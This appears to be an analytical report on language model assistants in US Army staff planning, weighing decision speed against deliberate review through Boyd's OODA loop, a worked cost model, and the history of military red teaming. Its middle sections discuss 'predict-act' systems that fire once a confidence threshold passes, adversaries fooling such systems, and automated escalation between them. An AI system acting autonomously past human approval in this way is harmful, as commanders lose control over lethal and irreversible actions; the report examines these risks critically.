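# Language Model Advisors in Military Command: Decision Speed and Deliberation

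## How a military staff plans and where language models enter

In military use, a language model assistant is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that headquarters staff use to read documents, draft orders, and propose or criticise plans. The US armed forces have offered such assistants to their whole workforce since December 2025, and military leaders promote them mainly for speed. But some steps in military planning are deliberately slow, because they exist to find flaws in a plan before soldiers have to carry it out.

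In any headquarters, the commander makes the decisions. A brigade commander, who leads several thousand soldiers in a handful of battalions, decides what the unit is trying to achieve, how much risk it will accept and which plan it will follow. The staff supports those decisions. It has an intelligence officer who studies the enemy and the ground, an operations officer who turns a plan into tasks, specialists in artillery, engineering and supply, and an executive officer who keeps the work moving. *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a staff guide from the US Army's Combined Arms Center (2020), says the staff's role is to help the commander understand situations, make and carry out decisions, control operations and judge progress, while keeping other headquarters informed. It adds that a commander's instinct can undo all of this work.

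### The seven steps

The US Army uses the military decision-making process, or MDMP, to turn a mission from higher headquarters into an order. Suppose a brigade receives orders to defend a river line, and its division expects the enemy there in thirty-six hours.

In the first step, receipt of mission, the staff produces documents but does not test anything. It collects maps, the division's order and its own running estimates (each section's current tally of facts, resources and assumptions), and works out how much time it has. It then sends the battalions a warning order, a short notice that gives the type of operation, the place and a rough timeline so that they can start moving.

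Mission analysis, the second step, has seventeen substeps. The staff searches the division's order for stated and implied tasks. An order to hold a river line, for example, probably implies preparing the bridges for demolition. The staff also studies the terrain, lists shortages, drafts a mission statement and briefs the commander. An assumption may enter the plan only if it is likely to be true and planning cannot continue without it, and the staff must keep trying to replace it with a fact. "Tanks cannot ford the river this week" combines several assumptions, about rainfall, a dam upstream and the enemy's engineers. The Combined Arms Center considers an unstated assumption often more dangerous than a stated one that turns out wrong. The staff also sets the criteria for judging plans before it develops any, which removes one source of bias. One of the guide's sample criteria, which suits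 the river example, is the number of hours the enemy needs to reach a given line. The benchmark is three hours, and longer is better.

In step three, course of action development, the staff draws up candidate plans. One might put most of the brigade's strength on the bank by the two bridges. Another might hold the bank thinly and keep an armoured battalion back to strike whoever gets across. Each plan must be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and recognisably different from the others. The staff tests the plans lightly against these criteria and produces a sketch and a written statement for each.

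Step four, course of action analysis, is the main test in the process. The staff wargames each plan move by move against the enemy's likely responses. For example, if the brigade blows the bridges and the enemy crosses on pontoons eight kilometres to the south, the staff must work out what forces the brigade can send and how soon they would arrive. The staff may find that the first plan leaves no forces available.

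Step five, course of action comparison, is also a test, in which the staff scores the plans against the criteria from mission analysis, often with weights. In step six, the commander approves a plan, changes it, or sends the staff back to work. Step seven, orders production, is document work again. In *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T*, King (2018) wrote that the operations officer builds the base order while the other sections draft annexes, and cautioned that a vital task may get lost if it appears only in an annex.

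Larger headquarters usually repeat this process. In a division, according to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, the daily round of meetings keeps it going: the daily update brief works as a small mission analysis, a plans working group develops courses of action, and short amending orders go out each day.

### One-third and two-thirds

A headquarters that plans for too long uses up time its subordinates need. Army doctrine therefore gives the commander and staff no more than one-third of the available time to go from receiving the mission to issuing the order, and leaves the rest to the units below. The river brigade has thirty-six hours, so its staff gets twelve and its battalions get twenty-four to make their own plans, dig in, lay obstacles and rehearse.

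*ATP 5-0.2-1* offers a rule of thumb for dividing the headquarters' share of the time: 30 to 35 per cent for receipt of mission and mission analysis, 15 to 20 for developing courses of action, 30 to 35 for the wargame, comparison and approval together, and 15 to 20 for writing the order. The river brigade would have about four hours to test the plans and choose one, and about two to write the order. If the executive officer also follows the guide's tip to set aside a quarter of the thirty-six hours for contingencies before dividing the rest, the time for testing and choosing falls to about three hours.

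Doctrine also has shortcuts for when there isn't time even for that. They come from a 2014 manual whose planning chapters the Army has since replaced with *Planning and Orders Production* (2022). The shortcut that saves the most time is to develop a single course of action, which the commander wargames mentally and hands to the staff to refine. It is meant only for severe shortages of time, because the staff has no other plan to compare and the commander is testing a plan that usually rests on the commander's own intuition. Hurried staffs were skipping parts of the method well before they had language models. According to *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, planning time is often extremely limited both in operations and at the Army's training centres, and units then often leave out steps.

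### What a language model does on a staff

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next, and it answers a request by writing a reply piece by piece. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, described the output of such systems as "convincing but not always correct". Errors are hard for a staff to spot because incorrect passages read as well as correct ones.

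The model's training cannot have included an order that the division wrote this morning. An officer can upload the order with a question, or the surrounding software can search a library of manuals, orders and reports and give the model the relevant passages, which is called retrieval. The model can then cite the paragraph it draws on, so the officer can check the answer against it. Retrieval does not help with arithmetic, for which the model needs a link to a program that calculates.

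In late May 2025, Army War College wargamers used Scale AI's planning assistant, Donovan, in a week-long classified game without connecting it to a route calculator. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, reported that when players asked for movement times, Donovan guessed instead of computing them. It also could not reason about geography, and it retained little of earlier exchanges unless someone managed its memory. These problems went unfixed because the contract that paid for the licences included no money for repairs. Models have improved a great deal since then, and connecting one to a route calculator is now ordinary engineering, but the finding is still relevant to any staff whose version lacks that connection.

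An assistant can take three roles on a staff, and they touch different steps of the MDMP.

As a clerk, a language model summarises the division's order, extracts the tasks, and drafts warning orders and annexes. This covers steps one and seven and much of step two. Google's Gemini did similar work for Wilcox and Pfaff, writing the abstract of their article, which one of them then lightly edited. A clerk's mistakes are comparatively easy to find because officers can check its output against the source text. But Wilcox and Pfaff also raise an objection that applies to the clerk as much as to the other roles. If officers gain something from planning beyond the plan itself, taking them out of key parts of the process loses some of that gain. For example, an intelligence officer who has read only a summary of the order goes into the wargame without knowing what the summary left out.

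As a proposer, the assistant generates courses of action in step three, as the experimental system COA-GPT does. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) credits AI of this kind with a faster tempo (the speed and rhythm of a force's decisions relative to its opponent's), more options and less work for the staff. Gallitelli also argues that predictions built on past experience cannot foresee when an enemy will do something unconventional, and that the enemy's reaction to a plan is uncertain. In the river example, an unconventional move would be a crossing at a point that seems a poor choice. Human planners also reason from past experience, so the objection is strongest where a staff treats the machine's options as the complete set.

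The critic looks for faults in a plan. It can list unstated assumptions, argue the enemy's side in the wargame, or raise questions such as what happens if the demolition charges fail. This is the work of a red team, the people or model assigned to challenge a plan. Unlike a clerk, a good critic adds to the staff's planning time, because somebody has to read each objection, decide whether it is serious and perhaps change the plan.

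### Tools in use and on trial late in 2026

GenAI.mil has the widest reach. The US Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War, announced this web portal in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilians and contractors. The portal started with Gemini, and Vincent reported that the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude is absent because the company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department insisted on any lawful use. The three models on the portal are approved for sensitive but unclassified material, so secret war plans do not belong there. The department offers ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy work, including planning, which is mostly the clerk's role.

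GenAI.mil had over 800,000 users by early January 2026, according to an official cited in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Department of War announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that the total had passed one million within two months of launch, and a September article by Graham (2026) was titled *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. These counts include everyone who logs on, from clerks filling out travel forms to division planners, so we can infer little from them about planning staffs. The portal's task force has worked more directly with fighting units, including the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*.

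Anonymous officials in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) gave different accounts of how far this has gone. One now refuses to see any product that the team has not run through AI at least once. Another complained of not being able to connect GenAI.mil to other software or build agents (programs in which a model carries out a series of actions on its own), and claimed to do in twenty minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. Access may be uneven, since the task force was teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents in July.

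Classified work runs on other systems, including the Maven Smart System, which drew attention for its part in the strikes on Iran. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as space, use Maven. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* describes how it spread from intelligence and operations into logistics, readiness and budgeting. Maven includes language models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier, that its users preferred the newer ChatGPT, and that they found Grok "way faster than both of them".

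Thunderforge comes closest to the MDMP. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying from technology companies, chose Scale AI in March 2025 to lead the prototype, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners and the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe as first users. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, the project is meant to pull details from masses of reports, help draft plans and run AI wargames of alternative courses of action, which would put all three roles in one toolkit. Staff officers now spend hundreds of hours gathering such details by hand, and the article reports the hope that Thunderforge will give everyone at headquarters more time to think.

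The department's AI strategy memo of January 2026 sets up an "Agent Network" to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to strikes, and a simulation project called Ender's Foundry. The memo also declares that "speed wins" and singles out cycle time and adoption rates to measure and manage, though both can improve while plans get worse.

### Two kinds of error, and the question they raise

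Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than its accuracy warrants. For example, a staff might accept an assistant's report that a river is too deep to ford without sending a patrol to look, because such reports are usually right. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) lists giving in to this bias under high stress among the dangers, along with the opposite failing, distrusting valid machine outputs. Canter has worked as a staff officer in the Pentagon and the White House and favours automating much of the job.

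Anchoring is the tendency of a first proposal to influence later judgement, whether it came from a person or a machine. If the first plan defends at the bridges, the second and third are likely to be variations on it. An assistant that produces a polished plan within minutes will very often supply the first one. One remedy is to ask another model. The Air Force's Personnel Center, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, recommends using the three models on GenAI.mil to get a first, second and third opinion. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes and the later ones have not been given the first one's answer.

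Both errors matter most in planned steps meant to find faults in a plan before the commander adopts it, such as the wargame or a red team's review. These steps can be called built-in challenge. Their value depends largely on their catch rate, the share of serious flaws they find in time to correct.

Suppose an assistant cuts the river brigade's order-writing from two hours to half an hour. The staff could use the ninety minutes to challenge the plan in a longer wargame, or give the time to the battalions, which may need it more. Or the commander could issue the order ninety minutes sooner because the force loses a lot for each hour it waits with an enemy on the way. If higher headquarters comes to expect that pace, the next brigade may get less time to plan. A wargame of the same length may also catch fewer problems than it used to if the plans are all variations on a machine's first draft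 and the officers have read only summaries. Whether faster order-writing strengthens or weakens the staff's challenge to a plan therefore depends on both how the saved time is used and how many problems the staff still catches per hour of wargaming.

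## What doctrine and theory say about deciding faster

The military case for deciding quickly owes most to John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who spent his retirement turning lessons from air combat into a general theory of conflict. Boyd described decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed, and the result of each action becomes something new to observe. Many officers know a shortened version of the theory, in which the side that completes the loop faster wins. Boyd did argue this, but he also argued much more, and the parts left out affect how much time a staff should spend looking for faults in its plan.

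### Why tempo is an advantage

The idea began with an aircraft competition in the 1970s. Boyd's mathematical model of fighter performance predicted a close contest between two prototypes, but the YF-16 won by a wide margin. Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, explain that Boyd attributed the result to how quickly the YF-16 could switch between manoeuvres. He thought the same quality had helped American pilots against the MiG-15 in Korea.

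Boyd then made a large jump from dogfights to war in general. Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, reproduces the slide that sets out the reasoning. A force that changes its actions faster than its opponent can follow becomes hard to predict. By the time the opponent acts on its picture of the situation, events have moved on. The results do not match what it expected, and it becomes confused and disordered. Suppose the enemy facing the river brigade needs six hours to turn a scout's report about the bridges into an assault. If the brigade can blow the bridges and shift its armoured battalion in four, the assault arrives at a position that no longer exists. The enemy has to plan again with less faith in its scouts, and the brigade may have moved again by the time the new plan is ready.

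On this account, deciding faster saves time and also makes the enemy's decisions worse. A slow review therefore gives the enemy time to work out what is going on, which the staff can't easily see from inside its own headquarters.

Boyd supported the argument with historical cases, including the Mongol attack on the Khwarazmian state in Central Asia in 1219–20 and the German invasion of France in 1940. The outnumbered Mongols attacked in widely separated columns and seemed to their victims to be everywhere at once. But Boyd also listed fast armoured offensives that failed, among them the German attack in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. He thought confusion was damaging in combination with menace. An enemy who is confused but in no danger can wait until the situation becomes clearer.

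These ideas entered American doctrine partly through Boyd's efforts. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), gives Boyd, General Al Gray and Colonel Mike Wyly much of the credit for the Marine Corps's adoption of manoeuvre warfare. Boyd taught it to new Marine officers for five years. He also talked often with the Army generals Donn Starry and Huba Wass de Czege about AirLand Battle, the Army's 1980s doctrine for fighting the Soviet Union in Europe.

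The Marine Corps's basic manual, *Warfighting* (1997), treats decision-making in combat as a competition against time, in which the side that consistently decides and acts faster gains a large, often decisive advantage. Since no plan will be perfect, it advises commanders to choose a promising one with acceptable risk and carry it out sooner than the enemy can. It calls for intuition at lower levels and in fluid situations, and for comparing several options at higher levels and in deliberate planning. The Army's *Operations* (2019) defines tempo relative to the enemy and warns that a high tempo uses up energy and resources.

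### The 2026 memorandum

In January 2026 the US Department of War made speed the organising principle of its AI policy. Its AI strategy was one of three memoranda dated 9 January, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, promoted it in a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy, which is addressed to senior leaders and combatant commanders, Hegseth argues that speed wins because military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future (Department of War, 2026). He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, but AI researchers use the word for the degree to which a system does what its designers and users intend. On that reading, the department is willing to field tools that sometimes depart from those intentions.

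Most of the memo concerns how quickly the department gets AI to its people. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within thirty days of their public release. He sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law, and expects denials of data requests to reach a senior official within seven days. The Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX* makes this focus clearer, with "speed wins" coming directly before a complaint about staffing and committee cycles that last months and years. In the U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, the Air Force and Space Force also use the slogan to refer to the pace of delivering AI tools to operators. Hegseth, quoted in an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, wants to accept more risk in buying equipment so as to face less of it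 in operations.

This is a reasonable argument about adoption, provided that a command can recover from its mistakes. If it takes on a poor assistant in March, its officers can report the faults and have a better version in April, and Hegseth says repeatedly that failure should speed up learning. Some command decisions can be corrected in the same way. A brigade that picks a bad supply route on Monday can pick another on Tuesday. But if it blows a bridge while its own armoured battalion is still on the far bank, it cannot undo the mistake.

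One part of the memo does apply to command. Hegseth orders metrics for "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" in all seven of the strategy's leading projects, including Agent Network, which covers both planning and strikes. The memo doesn't define operational cycle time. If officials measure it as the hours between receiving a mission and issuing an order, a staff can improve its score by shortening the wargame. Hegseth also asks for measures of mission impact, which could correct for this if they record how plans turned out. The department also promises "decision superiority" in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, but that could mean better decisions or just earlier ones.

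Fast adoption also affects planning staffs indirectly. Hegseth wants to clear blockers in several areas, including testing and certification. A staff that receives a model a month after its release may know little about where the model fails, so it has reason to check the output more carefully. Those checks take time, which counts against the staff under a cycle-time metric.

### What Boyd put at the centre

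Boyd doubted that better machines would fix command. *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026 edition), a briefing he kept revising until about 1991, starts from failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. He complained that the institutional response was always more sensors, more communications, and more and better computers.

Boyd called orientation the most important part of the OODA loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. By this he meant the picture of the world that people form from their inheritance, culture, past experience and present circumstances. An intelligence officer who is sure that the enemy will cross at the bridges, for example, might take reports of pontoons to the south for a deception. If the officer is wrong, going round the loop faster won't correct the mistake and may just bring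 the wrong decision sooner.

Boyd also thought that speed could harm the force using it. He argued that variety and rapidity lead to confusion and ultimately chaos when a force lacks harmony and initiative. A force with harmony but no variety becomes rigid and predictable. Harmony means that subordinates act in line with the commander's intent without waiting for detailed instructions. Boyd expected it to grow when people with different skills face the same varied situations together and come to see them in similar ways. They then need to communicate less, and he thought this was what really made a force quick.

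This supports Wilcox and Pfaff's objection to taking officers out of key parts of planning. Mission analysis and the wargame are among the occasions when officers form a common picture. If a model does most of that work, the order goes out earlier, but the officers may need longer to coordinate when the plan breaks down. Boyd's theory implies that time saved before the battle could be lost during it, but gives no way to estimate how much.

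One of his examples is the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, who in the June 1967 war had several independent ways of checking his picture of the battle and used them while the fighting was moving fast. Besides receiving the usual reports from below, Gavish visited his units, sent staff officers to follow two of his divisions, and listened to his subordinates' radio networks. By listening in, he once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a subordinate's headquarters.

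Boyd's slides contain plenty of support for haste, and Brown and Osinga accept that the popular reading is narrow rather than incorrect. They stress that relative tempo and variation in it are what matter, since an enemy can learn a constant pace. Raw speed matters most in tactics. Higher headquarters control more units and follow more events, so their decision loops take longer, and Boyd wanted the fast rhythm of small units to work within the slower rhythm of large ones. A division planning next week's attack need not move at the same pace as a platoon under fire.

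Major J. P. Storr, a critic of Boyd, objected that a real army has many decision processes running at once at different levels, and so has no single loop to speed up. Other critics, whose complaints Brown and Osinga summarise, point out that Boyd never tested the loop as a hypothesis and drew his history selectively from secondary sources. Storr's objection can be answered, since Boyd did describe separate loops at each level. The lack of testing is a more serious problem, and it weakens the case for orientation as much as the case for speed. Boyd gives a staff good reasons to care about both, but no idea of how many hours of review to give up for an earlier order.

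### From a loop to an arrow

Sam White, deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, thinks the OODA loop is already disappearing. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) describes the change in three stages. First, machines merge observing and orienting into one act of recognition, as when an F-35 combines its sensors into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, software begins to anticipate, for instance by using past movements and terrain to work out where an enemy will set up its defences. In the last stage, which White calls "predict-act", the system predicts what will happen, gives the prediction a confidence score, and acts by itself once the score passes a threshold. People make their decision earlier, when they set the threshold.

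White's clearest examples of predict-act are defensive weapons such as Phalanx, a ship's gun system that tracks incoming missiles and fires at where they are about to be. Predict-act makes sense there because people have no time to deliberate, but White worries that it will spread. An enemy can use false signals to fool a system that predicts events without modeling their causes, and, as Gallitelli also warned, such a system may miss an unconventional move. Two such systems may also trigger each other. White compares this with the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars of market value in minutes. Between nuclear powers, a faulty sensor could trigger one side's automatic response and then the other's before any leader knew there was a crisis.

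The argument is weakest where it moves from ship defence to a planning staff. White says that analytical software increasingly produces courses of action with confidence levels attached, and that commanders are moving towards authorising options in advance, but names no headquarters where a plan goes into effect without a person's approval. When a brigade staff has twelve hours to plan, a person has time to decide. The more immediate, though milder, danger for such a staff is that the commander still approves each plan but no longer has their own reasons for doing so.

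White's remedies are also relevant to that case. White recommends that networks have "circuit-breakers" that interrupt automatic action and alert commanders to possible deception, and that the default response to uncertainty be a defensive or waiting posture. Commanders should demand near-certainty in an unclear crisis short of war and accept less certainty in fast defensive fighting. Special teams should try to deceive their own side's AI, and staffs should have to reconstruct by hand, at random intervals, the reasoning behind a machine-made plan.

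Each of these measures has a drawback. A waiting posture is safe only if the alarm is false, and an enemy who learns what trips the circuit-breaker may trip it on purpose. The thresholds are useful only if predictions marked 95 per cent turn out right about 95 times in 100, and for rare events such as the opening of a war, nobody has enough cases to check. The random audits look the most practical for planning staffs. They take time on only a few plans, and they could show a headquarters whether its officers still understand what they are approving.

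In a comment beneath White's essay, the writer Bill Ault argues that its account of Boyd concedes too much. He says a fused picture on a screen improves observation, while orientation, in Boyd's sense, determines which predictions seem plausible and which oddities seem to matter. Merging observation and orientation may therefore bypass orientation without speeding it up. Ault adds that a confidence score reflects judgements people made months or years earlier about training data, labels and assumed enemy behaviour.

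A common proposal for dividing the work is to have machines predict and people judge. In *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022), James Johnson doubts that prediction and judgement can be separated so neatly. For example, to predict where the enemy will cross a river, someone has to decide whether a raid by fifty soldiers counts as a crossing, which past campaigns resemble this one, and whether a missed crossing is worse than a false alarm. These judgements are already part of the prediction when the commander sees it. The proposal may still work for narrow questions where people agree on what a right answer is, such as how long a column will take to cover forty kilometres.

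### When experts need to compare options

Part of the case for quick decisions comes from research on experts. The psychologist Gary Klein studied how experienced people such as fire commanders decide under pressure, and found that they seldom compare options. White uses Klein's recognition-primed decision model to argue that new military systems have in effect automated experts' instant pattern recognition.

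In Klein's model, set out in *Sources of Power* (1998), an experienced commander notices certain cues and recognises a familiar kind of situation. The commander then has a typical response in mind, along with expectations about what should happen next. If events violate those expectations, the commander stops and tries to explain the situation afresh. Otherwise, the commander imagines carrying out the response to find where it would go wrong. If it seems sound, the commander acts on it. If it has a fault, the commander modifies it, or drops it and considers the next one. In a well-known case, a fire lieutenant pulled a crew out of a house because the fire was hotter and quieter than a kitchen fire should have been. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon after the crew left.

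Ault points out that matching patterns is only the first of the abilities Klein describes, and that a system that supplies it may displace the others: noticing what is missing, simulating the plan, and building a story that explains the situation. Klein's experts use these abilities to challenge their own plans in their heads, within seconds or minutes. They test one plan at a time, and quickly, because they have seen many similar cases. An officer who accepts a model's plan because it looks right decides as fast as these experts but without testing the plan.

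In Klein's model, comparing options is sometimes worth the time. Klein expected recognition to work best for experienced people under time pressure, with changing conditions and unclear goals. He expected people to compare options when they lack experience, have to justify a choice to others, must reconcile competing interests, want the best option rather than a workable one, or face heavy calculation. Many of these conditions for comparison apply to a brigade staff. Its artillery, engineering and supply officers want different things, its commander answers to a division, and the staff has to calculate march times and fuel.

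Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist better known for studying the failures of intuition, later agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that trusting intuition also requires an environment with stable regularities and enough practice and feedback to learn them. Firefighters attend many fires, but few serving American officers have defended a river line against an enemy of similar strength. Training centres give them some practice. A commander facing a familiar task may therefore lose little by developing and refining a single course of action, but on an unfamiliar task intuition can't yet replace the steps of the MDMP that compare plans.

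### A worked example

None of these arguments specifies how long a staff should spend testing its plan. A simple calculation with invented figures shows what that time depends on.

Suppose the river brigade's plan has a serious flaw with probability 0.3, and that fighting with a flawed plan costs 100 units of whatever the commander cares about, such as soldiers, equipment and ground. With no review, the brigade expects to lose 0.3 × 100, or 30. Suppose a review has a catch rate of 0.5, and that fixing the flaws it finds is free. The review then saves 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. Against this stands the cost of delay, which is what the force loses for each hour it waits. The longest review that pays for itself is

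hours = (chance of a flaw × catch rate × cost of a flaw) ÷ cost of delay per hour

The review is worth having if it takes less than 7.5 hours when each hour of delay does 2 units of harm, or less than 2.5 hours when each hour does 6.

Suppose the staff now works from a language model's polished drafts and the catch rate falls to 0.2. The review then saves 6, and the limits drop to 3 hours and 1 hour. A commander who cuts the review is acting sensibly, given how little it finds. But the brigade now expects to lose at least 24 to uncaught flaws, up from 15.

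The same staff might have cut its reviews for a good reason. Suppose the model's plans are better, with a flaw in only 15 of every 100, and the catch rate stays at 0.5. Reviews would then find a flaw in about 7 or 8 plans out of 100, compared with 6 in the bad case, where drafts are polished and the catch rate is 0.2. A headquarters could hardly tell the two cases apart from the number of flaws found, though the expected loss from missed flaws is 7.5 in the good case and 24 in the bad one. To tell which case it was in, someone would have to plant known flaws in some plans and count how many the reviewers found.

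The 7.5 and 2.5 hours are upper limits on review time. The best length is usually shorter, because reviewers tend to find the obvious faults early. Suppose they find a quarter of all flaws in the first hour and half as many in each later hour as in the hour before, so that the catch rate climbs towards 0.5. The first hour then saves 7.5, the second 3.75 and the third about 1.9. If each hour of delay loses 2, the staff should stop after two hours, and if it loses 6, after one. If polished drafts reduce the number of flaws found each hour in the same proportion as before, the first hour saves only 3. The staff should then review for one hour if each hour of delay loses 2, and not at all if it loses 6.

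A model may also speed up the review itself, for example by listing unstated assumptions or playing the enemy's moves. The table shows what each version of the review gains or loses compared with no review, assuming it takes four hours by hand and one hour with a model's help.

| Review | Delay costs 2 an hour | Delay costs 6 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours by hand, catch rate 0.5 | +7 | −9 |
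| One hour with a model, catch rate 0.5 | +13 | +9 |
| One hour with a model, catch rate 0.2 | +4 | 0 |

When delay does serious harm, a manual review isn't worth doing, but a quick review of the same quality is. This is the strongest argument that speed and scrutiny can go together. When delay does little harm, a quick but weak review is worse than the slow one it replaced, and the staff should prefer the language model's review only if it catches more than 30% of the flaws.

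When the opponent gets faster too, the simplest effect is that the penalty for delay rises, say from 2 to 6, which moves the brigade from the left column of the table to the right. Its four-hour review is no longer worthwhile, although nothing about its own plans has changed.

A further problem arises if each side is reacting to the other. Suppose two similar headquarters face each other, with the same chance of a flaw, and each hour of lead gains 6 for the side ahead and loses 6 for the side behind. If both make the same choice, neither gains time, and each expects to lose 15 to missed flaws if they carry out the four-hour review or 30 if they skip it. Yet each side does better by skipping, whatever the other does. If its opponent reviews, a side that skips loses 30 to flaws but gains 24 from its lead, for a net loss of 6 instead of 15. If its opponent skips, a side that reviews loses 15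 to flaws and 24 from being behind, for a total loss of 39 instead of 30. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side makes the choice that is better for itself, and both end up worse off than if they had reviewed.

The trap arises only for some values. If each hour of lead is worth 2, a four-hour lead is worth 8, less than the 15 that the review saves, so both sides keep reviewing. Even if each hour is worth 6, both sides keep a one-hour review with a catch rate of 0.5, because skipping it gains only 6. If that catch rate falls below 0.2, the review saves less than 6, and both sides have a reason to drop it.

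## What red teaming does and what it costs in time

The worked example used invented catch rates because real ones are scarce. The closest evidence comes from red teaming, which the US military formalized after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and from laboratory research on groups in which someone is assigned to disagree.

### How the Army built red teams and let them go

The plan for Iraq rested on assumptions that soon failed. Planners overrated the Iraqi security forces, did not foresee that purging members of the Ba'ath Party could fuel an insurgency, and underrated the risk of sectarian violence. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) describes how commanders responded by building structured challenge into their planning. In 2004 the Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach this practice. According to *UFMCS Red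 teaming Update* (2019), the school grew out of recommendations from an intelligence task force under the Army's Chief of Staff. A U.S. Army article (2014) dates the founding to 2006, perhaps because the first students in the course for red team leaders graduated that May (*Army pilot program graduates students*, Richmeier, 2006).

The school started small, with eleven graduates from an 18-week course, according to Milburn (2007) in *Red Team U. creates critical thinkers*. TRADOC G2, the intelligence staff of the Army's training command, wrote that the curriculum is based on the premise that people and organisations fail in predictable ways, by almost imperceptible degrees, because of habits of mind that come largely from their culture. The Marine Corps and Special Operations Command each assigned a lieutenant colonel to the teaching staff, according to Small Wars Journal.

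Within a decade many combatant commands had red teams. In 2012 and 2013, Gerber served on the one at Central Command, which covers the Middle East. The team looked for biases, such as expecting the enemy to behave as the planners would, and for blind spots between sections of the staff. Above all, it looked for uncertain claims that the whole plan depended on but nobody had examined. A 2016 joint doctrine note and, later, the main manual on joint planning encourage commanders to use red teams for independent review.

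Support was already weakening by then. The Army closed the school in 2021 and named no successor. Coffee or Die reported that the Army wanted the school's $2.5 million budget for other priorities as it shut units dating from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and shifted its focus to Russia and China. Many commands kept "red cells" that imitate the enemy but gave up the teams that questioned their own side's reasoning.

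The red teaming that remains in doctrine varies by service. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) counts ten mentions of it in the 400-odd pages of the Army's 2022 planning manual, against 61 in the Marine Corps equivalent. Air Force doctrine covers it in two paragraphs and has red teams represent the enemy. Under the Army manual, qualified people would serve mainly at higher headquarters and take part in the wargame. In September 2024, Oren found 235 positions marked for red team qualifications across the active Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve. The river brigade would probably have no such positions. Its intelligence officer would play the enemy, and nobody would have the job of questioning the brigade's own thinking.

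### Five ways to test a plan

The methods differ in what they find and how long they delay the order. Except where a source gives a time, the figures below are rough estimates for the river brigade, which has about four hours to test its plans and choose one.

In an assumptions check, the staff lists the plan's assumptions, including unwritten ones. For each, they ask what evidence supports it, what happens to the plan if it is false, and what early sign would show that it is false. An engineer who doubts that the river is too deep for tanks might telephone the operators of the dam upstream. If an assumption is doubtful, the staff sends scouts to check it or starts a branch plan, which sets out what to do if events turn out differently. Checking ten assumptions at five minutes each takes fifty minutes. Gerber thinks a two-hour module would be enough to train new planners.

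Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders, also devised the premortem. The leader tells everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Each officer writes down why, and then they take turns reading out their reasons until no one has a new one. Daniel Kahneman, who recommended the method, allowed five to ten minutes for the writing, so the whole exercise might take half an hour. Since everyone has to assume failure, an officer can point out a weakness without seeming disloyal.

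The devil's advocate is a much older device. The Catholic Church created the office in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In a headquarters, the planners give the advocate their preferred plan and its assumptions. The advocate prepares and presents the strongest case against the plan, and the planners answer it or revise the plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critic must also offer a rival plan built on different assumptions. If the advocate prepares while others work on something else, hearing the case and revising the plan might add an hour.

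An independent red team consists of people who did not help write the plan. They read the same orders as the planners, define the problem for themselves, compare their understanding with the planners' and report to the commander. Three officers working for four hours use twelve hours of labour, which a brigade can hardly spare in a crisis. But if they work at the same time as the planners, they delay the order only by the time it takes to hear and act on their report, perhaps an hour. Oren, who wants red teams down to battalion level, accepts that the teams' unfamiliar exercises may lengthen planning.

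Enemy play in the planning wargame takes the most time. The operations officer makes a move, the intelligence officer responds as the enemy, and the operations officer counters. In King's account, the executive officer acts as referee and a scribe records each event for the order. The staff then adjusts the plan and moves to the next event. Dale Rielage, a red team specialist cited in CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, argues that a wargame's value depends largely on the quality of the enemy player.

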